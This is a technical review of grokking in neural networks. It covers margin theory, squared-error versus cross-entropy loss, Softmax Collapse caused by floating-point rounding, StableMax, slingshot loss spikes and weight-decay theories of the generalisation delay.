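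For modular arithmetic, there are good reasons to expect a larger normalised margin on the training set to lead to higher test accuracy, although a larger margin does not guarantee this in general. Mehendale and Chopra point to two results. Morwani and colleagues showed that maximising the margin produces the periodic features that grokked networks use. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that a preference for large margins explains grokking in a two-layer network with squared activations. Such a network can generalise from on the order of p^(5/3) training pairs, up to logarithmic factors, whereas kernel methods, which resemble lazy training, need on the order of p², a fixed share of the table. For these tasks, the theory predicts that a network trained on cross-entropy without weight decay would eventually generalise, at least in exact arithmetic and if its weights reach a direction close to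 the one that maximises the margin.

### A promise that takes 10^100 units of time

The same theory also shows how long this might take. Lyu and Li proved that, up to constant factors, the loss after training time T is

1/(T·(log T)^(2−2/L))

and the norm is (log T)^(1/L). A rough argument gives the same picture. The loss falls about as fast as exp(−margin), and also about as fast as 1/T, so the margin grows like log T. Each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The margin is proportional to ||θ||^L at a fixed normalised margin, so the norm grows like the L-th root of log T. In a three-layer network, a doubling of the norm requires log T to increase eightfold, for example from T = 10³ to T = 10²⁴.

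The direction of the weights also converges slowly. For logistic regression, a single-layer network, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks about as 1/log T, ignoring a slowly growing factor, so halving that distance means squaring the training time. Lyu and Li saw this slowness when they trained convolutional networks on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

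*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) measures the delay between fitting the training data and generalising on modular addition. The experiment is in an appendix and uses no weight decay, unlike the paper's main theorem. A two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons was trained on 40% of the pairs for p = 97, and training closely followed gradient flow. The network soon fitted the training set. Its test accuracy then rose slowly from about 0% to 100% as the training time increased from 10^100 to 10^10,000. With a small weight decay, the same architecture generalised after about 10^7 steps.

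In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) cite Lyu and colleagues as estimating that grokking on cross-entropy without weight decay would take approximately 10^100 steps. This misreads the estimate in two ways. Test accuracy only begins to rise at 10^100, and the full transition takes until 10^10,000. The figure is also a sum of learning rates, not a number of steps. At the constant learning rate of 0.002 that Lyu and colleagues used with weight decay, a sum of 10^100 would take about 5 × 10^102 steps, which is still impractical.

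Lyu and colleagues could observe such astronomically long times only because they divided the learning rate by the current loss. Since the loss is roughly 1/T, each step increases the elapsed time T by a fixed fraction, so the logarithm of T grows in proportion to the number of steps. This let the network reach the general solution in a feasible number of steps. Most of the delay comes from the vanishing gradient rather than the distance the weights have to travel.

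These rates assume plain gradient descent and exact arithmetic, but real training often uses neither. Adam's normalised steps enlarge the weights much faster than the formula predicts. Liu, Cao and colleagues report that rounding errors in the loss also make parameter norms grow faster than logarithmically. The theorem is best read as describing what training on cross-entropy converges towards, and why convergence is too slow to be practical unless something keeps the gradient from shrinking.

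### Squared error has a preferred scale

For squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit zₖ is 2(zₖ − tₖ), where tₖ is its target of 1 or 0. The same calculation as before gives

d/dt (½||θ||²) = 2L × the average of (z_y − Σₖ zₖ²)

or, with the correct class taken out of the sum,

d/dt (½||θ||²) = 2L × the average of (z_y(1 − z_y) − Σ zₖ² over the wrong classes)

The first term is positive while the correct output lies between 0 and 1, and negative once it exceeds its target of 1. Non-zero outputs for the wrong classes always push toward smaller weights. With logits of (4, 1, 0), the bracket is 4 − 17 = −13, so squared error would shrink the example network's weights, whereas cross-entropy enlarges them at the same point. Multiplying the logits (2, 1, 0) by a factor c makes the bracket 2c − 5c², which is zero at c = 0.4, the factor with the lowest squared error in the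 first section's table.

Squared error also keeps the gradient large for longer in networks whose outputs are still far from their targets. Full training accuracy requires only that the correct output be the largest. That output may be 0.3 when its target is 1, and the error of 0.7 still contributes to the gradient in proportion to its size. The cross-entropy gradient instead shrinks exponentially as the margins grow.

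Prieto and colleagues use the preferred scale to explain why shallow networks trained with squared error can grok without weight decay. The loss itself limits the norm of the weights.

Mehendale and Chopra's results support this explanation only in part. Their network has one hidden layer with squared activations, so its degree is 3. It grokked at about step 12,600 without its outputs having overshot. The median output for the correct class was 0.60 at step 20,000 and only 0.73 by step 100,000. The gradient pointed outward throughout this period, and the norm of the first layer's weights grew from 731 to 1,059. In runs without weight decay, it reached 1,252. Squared error thus allowed considerable radial growth after generalisation, but ruled out unlimited growth that would leave the network with ever less gradient.

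Depth is a greater difficulty. The formula for squared error applies at any degree L, so deeper networks have a preferred scale too. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise without regularisation when Prieto and colleagues trained them in the same settings. Multiplying the logits by a constant lengthened or shortened the delay in the shallow networks, but no constant they tried produced grokking in the deeper ones. One possible reason is that a deeper network can match its targets almost exactly before it has learned the rule. Both parts of the gradient then vanish, and no margin theorem guarantees further improvement, as one does for cross-entropy. Limiting the norm seems to help, but it does not guarantee that the weights will turn in a useful direction.

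Direct comparisons of the two losses are consistent with this. At a learning rate of 0.001, all five of Mehendale and Chopra's networks trained with squared error grokked. Of the five trained with cross-entropy, only one reached 95% test accuracy within 100,000 steps, although their average at the end was 94%. At learning rates of 0.003 and 0.01, all five cross-entropy networks grokked, after about 27,500 and 10,100 steps respectively. Cross-entropy therefore slowed generalisation without preventing it. These networks were trained with weak weight decay, which a higher learning rate also strengthens in AdamW, so the faster grokking has more than one possible cause. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise found that, on handwritten digits, grokking was clearer with squared error than with cross-entropy, which required cutting the dataset to 200 images.

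### How closely gradients follow the weights

To measure how much of real training goes into rescaling, Prieto and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each parameter update and the direction of naïve loss minimisation. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In their networks for modular addition, the cosine rose soon after the network had fitted the training set, reaching up to 0.9 in the output layers. In a one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in the embedding and unembedding matrices and also substantial in the weights of the feed-forward block. The embedding matrix converts numbers into internal vectors, and the unembedding matrix converts internal vectors into logits.

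These values are far above chance. An output layer with 200 inputs and 113 outputs has 22,600 weights, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of around 0.007. At a cosine of 0.9, most of each update rescales the weights, but the perpendicular part is still nearly half as long as the aligned part, so the weights also keep changing direction.

Mehendale and Chopra measured the alignment in their squared-error networks at three points after generalisation. The first two rows of the table below are their averages over 15 runs, and the last two follow from those averages.

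| | Step 20,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between −g and the weights | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Length of the gradient (× 10⁻⁷) | 34 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Radial part (× 10⁻⁷) | 6.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Tangential component (× 10⁻⁷) | 33 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

They also confirmed that the dot product of the gradient and the weights matched the formula from Euler's identity to every printed digit. The cosine rose almost fivefold even though the outward pull weakened by a factor of about four, since the tangential component weakened by a factor of nearly 40. The gradient aligned with the weights mainly because the network had little left to learn in any other direction.

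The weights also grew unevenly. Between the first and last measurements, the 65 strongest singular directions of the first layer, which are the input patterns it responds to most, grew in combined size from 659 to 1,002, while the other 63 grew only from 316 to 344. Uniform scaling would have enlarged both groups by the same proportion. The structure of the weights can therefore change despite a high cosine with the weight vector, particularly when the changes add up over tens of thousands of steps.

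### Does alignment explain the delay?

Alignment between gradients and weights is, on its own, weak evidence that radial growth delays generalisation, because it appears in networks that have generalised as well as in those that have not. Lyu and Li's inequality implies that gradients eventually align with the weights in any homogeneous network that fits its data with cross-entropy, whether it has memorised the examples or learned the rule. For deep linear networks, *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* proves the stronger result that every layer eventually aligns with its own gradient. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks, the cosine between gradients and weights was highest long after the networks had generalised.

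The timing in Prieto and colleagues' experiments is more suggestive, since the alignment appeared just after the network had fitted its training set, when the delay begins. But the cosine is a ratio, so it rises if the radial part grows or if the tangential part shrinks for some other reason, such as a lazy network having learned all it can from its initial features. Removing the radial part might speed up generalisation in the first case, but in the second the remaining gradient would be just as small as before.

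The same measured alignment could have different consequences under plain gradient descent and Adam. In plain gradient descent, the radial part of a step does not reduce the tangential part of the same step. It slows training only later, by enlarging the margins and shrinking future gradients. Adam comes closer to giving each step a fixed length, so a large radial part can immediately reduce how far the weights turn. When the cosine between the step and the weights is 0.9, only about 44% of the step's length is perpendicular to the weights.

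Stopping the growth tests whether it delays generalisation. Prieto and colleagues did this with ⊥Grad, which discards the radial part of the gradient. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh, 2026) applies the same split to a network's hidden activations. It penalises activations whose length strays from a fixed value, and networks trained this way grokked up to six times faster on modular arithmetic. This is better evidence of a cause than any cosine, but it points to the size of the activations, which can change while the weight norm stays the same. Truong likewise found that under cross-entropy, most of the norm's effect on the delay came from the scale of the logits.

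## When growing logits exceed floating-point precision

When growing logits make the margins large enough, rounding sets part of the gradient to exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues argue that this error, Softmax Collapse, is why networks trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay often fail to grok. Later experiments support much of their argument but also show that the weights can keep moving, sometimes violently, after the collapse.

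### How addition loses small numbers

Most grokking experiments use float32 numbers, which have a sign, an exponent and 24 binary digits, equivalent to about seven decimal digits. The exponent allows for numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but the gaps between numbers near 1 are much larger. The first float32 number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. Adding 0.00000005 to 1 gives a sum closer to 1 than to that next number, so the result rounds back to 1, which is called an absorption error. These errors make the order of additions matter. Adding 0.00000005 to 1 twice still gives 1, but adding the two small numbers together first, and then to 1, gives about 1.00000012.

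The softmax contains a sum of this kind. Standard implementations first subtract the largest logit from all the others, because the exponential of anything above about 88 is too large for float32. If the prediction is right, the correct class y then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, and the wrong classes together contribute

S = Σ exp(−(z_y − z_k))

The loss is log(1 + S), and its derivative with respect to the correct logit is 1/(1 + S) − 1. If S is so small that the computer rounds 1 + S to 1, the computed loss and derivative are both exactly zero.

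When one wrong class dominates the sum, S is about exp(−margin). Prieto and colleagues take S to vanish below 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next number, which gives a threshold of 23 ln 2, or about 15.9. The actual threshold is slightly higher, because computers normally round to the nearest number and any S above half the gap rounds up. S vanishes only below 2⁻²⁴, at a margin of 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. This is the figure that Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give for float32. The same calculation works for other number formats:

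| Format | Binary digits | Gap above 1 | Margin at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0078 | 5.5 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 7.6 |
| float32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.6 |
| float64 | 53 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.7 |

The threshold can be higher when many wrong classes have similar logits, because their contributions add up. For 112 wrong classes with equal logits, the margin would have to be larger by ln 112, or about 4.7, provided the computer adds the small terms to each other before adding the 1.

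Barron and colleagues illustrate the error with the logits (9, −9, −9), where the first class is correct. Each wrong class contributes exp(−18), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, to the denominator:

| | Exact value | Standard float32 result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient, correct class | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient, each wrong class | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum of the three gradients | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

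The gradients for the wrong classes stay nonzero because the computer calculates their numerators without adding anything to 1, and float32 numbers near zero are very finely spaced. The two-layer example network from the earlier sections would collapse in the same way if all its weights grew by a factor of 2.4, raising its margin from 3 to about 17.

### Collapse and the end of generalisation

To test whether collapse prevents grokking, Prieto and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and computed the softmax in float16, float32 or float64. At every epoch, they measured what fraction of the training examples had collapsed. With the larger training sets, test accuracy rose until collapse set in and then stopped rising. This happened earliest in float16 and latest in float64, so higher precision led to higher test accuracy. When trained on 40% of the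 pairs, the networks collapsed before test accuracy had improved at all, even in float64.

The runs differed only in precision, so the comparison is strong evidence that rounding can interrupt generalisation. It is weaker evidence that rounding is the main obstacle on small training sets, because switching to float64 more than doubles the margin at which collapse occurs, yet the network trained on 40% of the pairs still reached the larger margin without learning the rule.

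In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues took a network that would normally generalise and multiplied the correct class's logit by zero at every step from epoch 6,000 onwards. This removed the gradient for the correct class, and test accuracy stopped improving, much as it had after natural collapse. The intervention is cruder than collapse, however, because the zeroed logit still enters the softmax and so changes the gradients for the wrong classes too.

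### StableMax

Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Their version, StableMax, gives class k the probability s(z_k)/Σ s(z_j), where

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0

s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

When a positive logit increases by 1, s also increases by 1, while the exponential grows by a factor of about 2.7. As a logit becomes more negative, s approaches zero far more slowly than the exponential does. For example, s maps the logits (9, −9, −9) to 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.98 instead of the 0.99999997 it gets with softmax. In float32, logits of the form (a, −a, −a) collapse at a ≈ 8.7 with softmax, but only at a ≈ 5,800 with StableMax. StableMax is equivalent to compressing each positive logit x to log(x + 1) and each negative one to −log(1 − x), then applying softmax.

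With StableMax, the networks trained on 40% of the pairs grokked without any regularisation. Their weight norm rose substantially as they grokked, so a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. The output layer developed a sparse set of frequencies similar to those Nanda and colleagues found in networks trained with weight decay, although Prieto and colleagues call this analysis of the output layer very superficial.

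StableMax avoids a rounding error, but it also makes the gradient larger. In the example, the correct class's probability is 0.02 short of 1 under StableMax and 0.00000003 short under the softmax, so the gradient would be far larger under StableMax even in exact arithmetic. The experiment therefore cannot separate the harm done by rounding from that done by a vanishing gradient. StableMax also does not stop naïve loss minimisation, since scaling up the logits of a fitted network still lowers the loss. The networks still generalise late.

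Prieto and colleagues obtained grokking with two related changes: replacing the exponential with a quadratic approximation and penalizing the size of the logits. Milder remedies worked less well. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 100,000 only delayed the collapse, since the network can compensate by producing larger logits. Label smoothing, which sets the correct class's target slightly below 1, gives the margin a finite best value. It prevented the collapse, but test accuracy did not reach 100%.

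StableMax has since been used outside grokking research. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about 7 million parameters for Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles, with a StableMax loss for stability. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model also used StableMax. The same paper proposes two variants, StableMax3 and StableMax5, which use polynomials of degree three and five to follow the exponential more closely. These uses provide little evidence about grokking, because Jolicoeur-Martineau also applied weight decay and the reported Sudoku comparisons do not isolate the effect of the loss. On larger image and text benchmarks, Prieto and colleagues found that StableMax lowered accuracy.

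### Lost weight updates and Adam's ε

Rounding can also erase a weight update after the gradient has been computed. Near 0.1, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so at a learning rate of 0.01, a nonzero gradient below about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ leaves a weight of 0.1 unchanged. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network with SGD on 30% of the pairs, the share of lost updates grew substantially as the gradient shrank, while the number of gradients that were exactly zero stayed about the same. For this reason, they could not demonstrate grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, even though in theory longer training should have been enough.

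Adam largely avoids this problem because its steps stay large until √v̂ falls below ε. In some of Prieto and colleagues' runs, the steps became so small after that point that learning stopped before any collapse. A smaller ε would have let learning continue.

Barron and colleagues calculated where this leads when the optimiser also applies weight decay. If a weight has stopped moving, its gradient step and its decay must cancel:

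g/(|g| + ε) = −λθ

As long as |g| is much larger than ε, the left side is about 1 in size, however small the gradient is. After the network has fitted its data, |g| falls roughly like exp(−margin). The two sides balance when |g| is about ελ|θ|, so the margin settles near log(1/ε), up to a constant that depends on the weights and the decay. With corrected arithmetic, the margins in the transformers ended at 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for ε = 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, close to the predicted 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8.

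Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸ leads to a margin just above the float32 threshold of 16.6, so experiments that use weight decay at common settings can still run into Softmax Collapse. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the predicted margin is 16.1, just below the threshold, and training settles without collapsing. Without weight decay, nothing balances the remaining gradient step, so margins keep growing past log(1/ε).

### How collapse produces slingshots

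Long after a network has fitted its training set, its loss sometimes jumps from nearly zero to the level of random guessing and then falls again, and this cycle can repeat many times. Thilak and colleagues described these spikes in 2022 and called them slingshots. Prieto and colleagues suspected that they were connected to Softmax Collapse but left the question open. In a 2026 ICML paper, Liu, Cao and colleagues traced the spikes to the gradients that remain after the collapse.

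The argument concerns the output layer, which has one row of weights W_k for each class and takes as input the features h, the outputs of the last hidden layer. The gradient for row k is (q_k − t_k)h, where q_k is the predicted probability of class k, and t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and targets each sum to 1, so in exact arithmetic the gradients sum to zero across the classes. An update can therefore change individual rows but not their mean, W_G.

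Collapse breaks this balance because the correct row gets no update while the wrong rows still move away from the features. If r is the total probability on the wrong classes, K the number of classes and μ_G the mean feature vector over the training set, a step of gradient descent changes the mean row as follows:

W_G ← W_G − (ηr/K)·μ_G

The gradient for the features also changes. It now contains a part r·W_G, which exact arithmetic would have cancelled, so the features drift too:

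μ_G ← μ_G − ηr·W_G

The first update turns W_G away from the mean feature μ_G. Subtracting a vector that points away from μ_G makes μ_G longer, which pushes W_G further away. The two vectors end up pointing in opposite directions, and both grow by a factor of 1 + ηr/√K per step. Liu, Cao and colleagues call this exponential growth Numerical Feature Inflation. In their proof, they assume that the features of each class have almost converged to a single point, that training can move the features freely, and that r changes slowly.

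The growth is too slow to notice under plain gradient descent at normal learning rates. With 97 classes, r = 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001, the vectors would take about 7 × 10¹¹ steps to double. Adam can raise the effective step size to η/ε, or 100,000, which cuts the doubling time to about 7,000 steps. To check the role of step size, Liu, Cao and colleagues switched from Adam to plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 100,000 once the loss had reached zero. A spike appeared at about the same epoch as with Adam, but the network did not recover.

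The drift of W_G changes all the logits of an example by the same amount, so it doesn't affect any prediction directly. But examples near a decision boundary have a larger r and drift faster than the rest. The features within a class spread out until the margins of some examples fall back below the threshold. For these examples, the gradient for the correct class suddenly reappears.

Adam takes a large step because its running averages have adapted to tiny gradients. Liu, Cao and colleagues estimate that the typical gradient before a spike is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and that the returning gradient is at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With running averages that keep 90% of the old gradient and 95% of the old squared gradient, m̂ rises to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and √v̂ to only 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. At a learning rate of 0.001, this gives a step of about 0.0004. The measured steps were around 0.00001 before the spike and then clustered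 near ±0.0004, which matches the estimate. When so many weights move that far at once, the network's predictions become almost random.

Several interventions support this account. The spikes disappeared when Liu, Cao and colleagues computed only the loss in float64 and kept the weights in float32. Subtracting the mean gradient from every class, which restores the zero sum, also eliminated them. Raising Adam's ε to 10⁻⁶ made spikes rarer, and raising it to 10⁻⁵ eliminated them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, spikes occurred in all 20 runs with four types of network, but not with ResNet18, where r kept falling too quickly for the feedback to build up.

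### Collapse can interrupt learning without ending it

In Liu, Cao and colleagues' runs on division modulo 97 without weight decay, each slingshot coincided with a jump in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. This revises Prieto and colleagues' view that collapse ends learning. Prieto and colleagues had acknowledged that the wrong classes can still move the weights, and suggested that slingshots might allow grokking by preventing full collapse. In Liu, Cao and colleagues' account, collapse causes the slingshots, which restart learning.

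The steps in accuracy do not prove that the spikes help. Liu, Cao and colleagues suggest that the disturbance helps the network find flatter solutions, but they do not test this directly. Barron and colleagues found that a spike can also undo some of what a network has learned. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, a spike around step 1,250 reduced test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With corrected arithmetic, accuracy passed the same step smoothly and rose to 85%.

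Barron and colleagues' correction changes how the computer evaluates cross-entropy but, unlike StableMax, leaves the mathematical loss function unchanged, so it isolates the effect of rounding. It calculates the loss from S with a function that is accurate for small inputs, without first storing 1 + S, and sets the correct class's gradient to minus the sum of the other classes' gradients. The result on a² + b² supports Prieto and colleagues' central claim that, without weight decay, rounding alone can stop a network from generalising well. But this network was already generalising when it reached the float32 threshold, unlike the networks trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 113.

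Barron and colleagues also compared several remedies on addition modulo 31, with a weight decay of 1 and half of the pairs for training. The table gives the mean final test accuracy in float32 over three to five runs:

| Loss calculation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Corrected cross-entropy | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Standard, with mean gradient subtracted | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
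| StableMax | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

The poor results in the third row help to separate the two consequences of collapse. Subtracting the mean gradient removes the slingshots, but it gives the correct class only 1/K of the gradient it should have, or about 3% with K = 31 classes. Training became smooth, yet accuracy stayed below 50% at the two smaller values of ε. The missing gradient for the correct class can therefore prevent generalisation even without slingshots, as Prieto and colleagues argued. The differences between standard cross-entropy and StableMax are too small to interpret, given the variation between runs.

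Standard cross-entropy still reached well over 90% in these runs, so collapse does not prevent generalisation when weight decay is present, but it does slow it down. At ε = 10⁻⁸, all five networks with the corrected loss grokked sooner than those with the standard loss. Some grokking delays measured in float32 may therefore be partly due to limited numerical precision. Earlier studies by Nanda and colleagues and by Varma and colleagues avoided this problem by using float64.

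Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rediscovered the error in widely used libraries such as PyTorch and JAX by checking general properties of the functions on random inputs. Small differences between implementations can also affect training. Prieto and colleagues noticed that models trained with a simple rewrite of PyTorch's log-softmax kept learning after the loss had reached exactly zero, and did better on grokking tasks than models trained with the official version.

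### Collapse in larger-scale training

Slingshots require nearly all training examples to collapse at once, which rarely happens when each step uses a small batch. Liu, Cao and colleagues trained an image network, VGG11, for a million steps on batches of 256 examples. About half of the examples collapsed, but the others kept supplying gradients, and no spikes appeared. The features and logits still grew rapidly late in training, and removing the mean row of the output layer slowed this growth considerably.

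They also trained a language model with 110 million parameters on about 13 billion tokens of web text, without weight decay. Of the roughly 131,000 tokens in each step, about 4,000 had a loss of exactly zero. Many were highly predictable parts of templates, such as the end of "example.org".

Here, higher precision made the logits grow more. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 when the loss was computed in float32 and 498 in float64. Liu, Cao and colleagues attribute the growth to the unequal frequency of words. Common tokens pull the mean row and the mean feature in the same direction, whereas rounding error pushes them apart and so partly restrains the growth. Removing the mean row stabilised the logits. The experiment confirms that collapse occurs in language models, but it is evidence against rounding as a general explanation for growing logits.

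### Sensitivity to the computing environment

Rounding can decide whether a network generalises even without Softmax Collapse. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10, using the same 300 random seeds with one processor thread and with four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore how the sums are rounded. For 49 of the 300 seeds, one run reached a test accuracy of at least 70% at some point in training and the other never did. For one seed, the best accuracies of the two runs were 25% and 100%.

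The overall success rate hardly changed, with 74 networks generalising on one thread and 81 on four. Similarly, 19 of 100 seeds had different outcomes on a CPU and a GPU, but the totals generalising were 86 and 85. These rounding differences seem to affect which networks generalise but not how many, whereas Softmax Collapse systematically hinders generalisation.

Ootani's model is tiny, and its training accuracy was only briefly ahead of its test accuracy, so the study mainly measures whether networks generalise rather than how long they take. It is still relevant to experiments that try to shorten the grokking delay, because if a network generalises with an intervention and its paired control does not, the difference may come from rounding. Thread count and GPU had both appeared to affect Ootani's success rate, but these effects disappeared in comparisons of runs paired by seed.

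## How weight decay slowly shrinks the norm

Weight decay opposes the growth in the weight norm that makes gradients vanish and leads to Softmax Collapse. It shrinks the norm slowly, over a time inversely proportional to its strength, and several theories derive the length of the grokking delay from this timescale. But the norm can shrink a lot without changing what a network computes, so these theories also have to explain why shrinking the norm should improve test accuracy.

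### Where decay and growth balance

Weight decay pulls the weights straight inward, along the weight vector. Under gradient flow they follow

dθ/dt = −g − λθ

where λ is the rate of decay per unit of training time. PyTorch's AdamW uses the same convention. For cross-entropy in a network of degree L, decay adds one term to the earlier growth formula:

d/dt (½||θ||²) = L × the average of (z_y − Σₖ qₖzₖ) − λ||θ||²

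Weight decay adds nothing to the formula for the direction of the weights. The norm stops changing when the first term, which pushes the weights outward, equals the second, which pulls them inward. Once the network has fitted its training set, growth in the norm soon weakens the outward push exponentially while the inward pull keeps rising, so the two eventually become equal.

In the two-layer example network, with logits (4, 1, 0) and a squared norm of 10, the push is 0.42. A decay of λ = 0.001 pulls back with only 0.01, so the weights grow. If their direction stayed fixed, they would settle at these values:

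| λ | Norm at balance | Margin at balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.81 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 6.5 |
| 0.0001 | 5.41 | 8.8 |

Weakening the decay tenfold adds only about 2.2 to the margin. Under gradient flow, even λ = 10⁻⁷ would keep this network's margin below 16.6, the point at which the softmax collapses in float32. Adam reaches a different balance, which depends on ε, because it rescales the loss gradient but not the weight decay.

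Decay also prevents the gradient from vanishing. At the balance, the radial part of the gradient must equal λ||θ||, so the weight vector turns at the rate

||g_tan||/||θ|| = λ × ||g_tan||/||g_rad||

In the example, the tangential component is about 1.9 times the radial component, so with λ = 0.001 the vector turns by about 0.002 radians per unit of time. At that rate, turning one radian takes about 500 units, which is of order 1/λ. Decay does not turn the vector directly, but without it the turning rate would keep falling towards zero.

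Prieto and colleagues explain the grokking delay by the same trade-off. They tracked the classification loss and the squared-norm penalty during training with weight decay. At first the classification loss fell while the penalty rose, but later both fell. They interpret this to mean that enlarging the logits initially reduces the classification loss by more than it increases the penalty. Once this is no longer true, the sum of the two can fall only through updates that do more than enlarge the logits, and the network begins to generalise. Their plots of SGD's path are consistent with this interpretation. The test loss initially rose both with and without weight decay, but with weight decay the training and test losses later fell together.

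This explains why training changes course, but the balance may come too early to account for the whole delay. In the example network with λ = 0.001 and a fixed direction, the norm comes within 2% of its final value after about 130 units of time, well short of 1/λ = 1,000. Most of a delay of about 1/λ would therefore have to come from the slow change in direction afterwards. Prieto and colleagues suggest that decay's effect on the effective learning rate might explain why generalisation is so sudden.

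### A norm that starts too large

The norm can also delay generalisation if it is large from the beginning. Lyu and colleagues proved a theorem about this case, under the following assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous of degree L and its outputs are twice continuously differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU.
- Training starts from αθ₀, where θ₀ is a fixed vector and α is large, and the untrained network outputs zero for every input.
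- The decay λ is small, shrinking as a power of 1/α.
- Training follows gradient flow on a two-class problem with an exponential loss.
- A linear classifier could separate the training examples if it used the gradient ∇f(θ₀; x) as the features of each input x.

The theorem describes the network shortly before and shortly after the time (ln α)/λ, in the limit of large α. For any c between 0 and 1, the network at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ is still in the lazy training regime, where it makes the same predictions as the largest-margin linear classifier on its initial gradient features. By time (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, the weights have at some moment come close to a direction that satisfies the KKT conditions for maximising the normalised margin. Because c can be arbitrarily small, the switch is short compared with the time before it.

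The proof rests on an estimate of the weights during the wait. The gradient barely turns them, so they stay close to αe^(−λt)θ₀, a vector of fixed direction and decaying length. Let δ be the small amount by which the weights, divided by αe^(−λt), differ from θ₀. Homogeneity and a first-order approximation give

f(θ; x) ≈ (αe^(−λt))^L ⟨∇f(θ₀; x), δ⟩

The factor in front amplifies any change of direction δ. While this factor is huge, the network can fit the training set with a tiny δ, without learning new features. As the norm decays, the amplification falls and δ has to grow to keep the data fitted. Near αe^(−λt) = 1, the required change is as large as θ₀ and the linear approximation breaks down.

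For α = 100, λ = 0.001 and a network of degree 2, the numbers are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Time | αe^(−λt) | Amplification | Change of direction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 2,303 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3,454 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4,605 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The transition comes at (ln 100)/0.001, or about 4,600 units of time, which is 2.3 million steps at a learning rate of 0.002. Halfway there, the direction of the weights has changed by only about 1%. Because the decay is exponential, the change is sudden and the delay grows only with the logarithm of α. Starting with weights 10,000 times too large, instead of 100 times, would only double the delay.

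Under the theorem, the norm can play a causal role even though the network is homogeneous. Lyu and colleagues point out that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm, so differences in expressive power cannot explain a "Goldilocks" range of norms. In their account, the norm matters because it determines how far the weights must turn to fit the data.

Experiments by Lyu and colleagues also show that the later solution can be worse. They trained a simple model that computes a weighted sum of 100,000 input coordinates, where each coefficient equals u² − v² for two trainable weights u and v. Early in training, the model tends towards solutions that spread the coefficients over many coordinates, and later towards solutions that use few. In the first experiment, the label depended on only three coordinates. With 256 training examples and a weight decay of 0.001, the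 model fitted the training data quickly but reached 100% test accuracy only after a sharp transition. They then chose data that suited the early kind of solution. With 32 training examples, test accuracy began at 100% and later dropped to nearly 50%, which they called "misgrokking". Weight decay moves the network towards a particular kind of solution, and whether test accuracy rises depends on whether the task has a solution of that kind.

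A parallel theorem covers squared error, and Lyu and colleagues tested it by having a network complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The theory predicts that the network will at first fill every missing entry with zero. With α = 10, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, training loss reached its minimum in about 10 steps, but test loss fell only after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, which is only in rough agreement. In their experiments on modular addition, larger initial weights and weaker decay both lengthened the delay, as predicted. When decay exceeded a certain strength, even training accuracy collapsed.

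### A delay set by the ratio of two norms

Most grokking experiments start from weights of ordinary size, where α is about 1 and ln α is close to zero. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed a formula for such runs, based on two measured quantities: the squared norm when the network has memorised the training set, V_mem, and the squared norm after it has grokked, V_post. If each step shrinks the squared norm by a fraction γ, getting from one to the other takes about

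(1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post)

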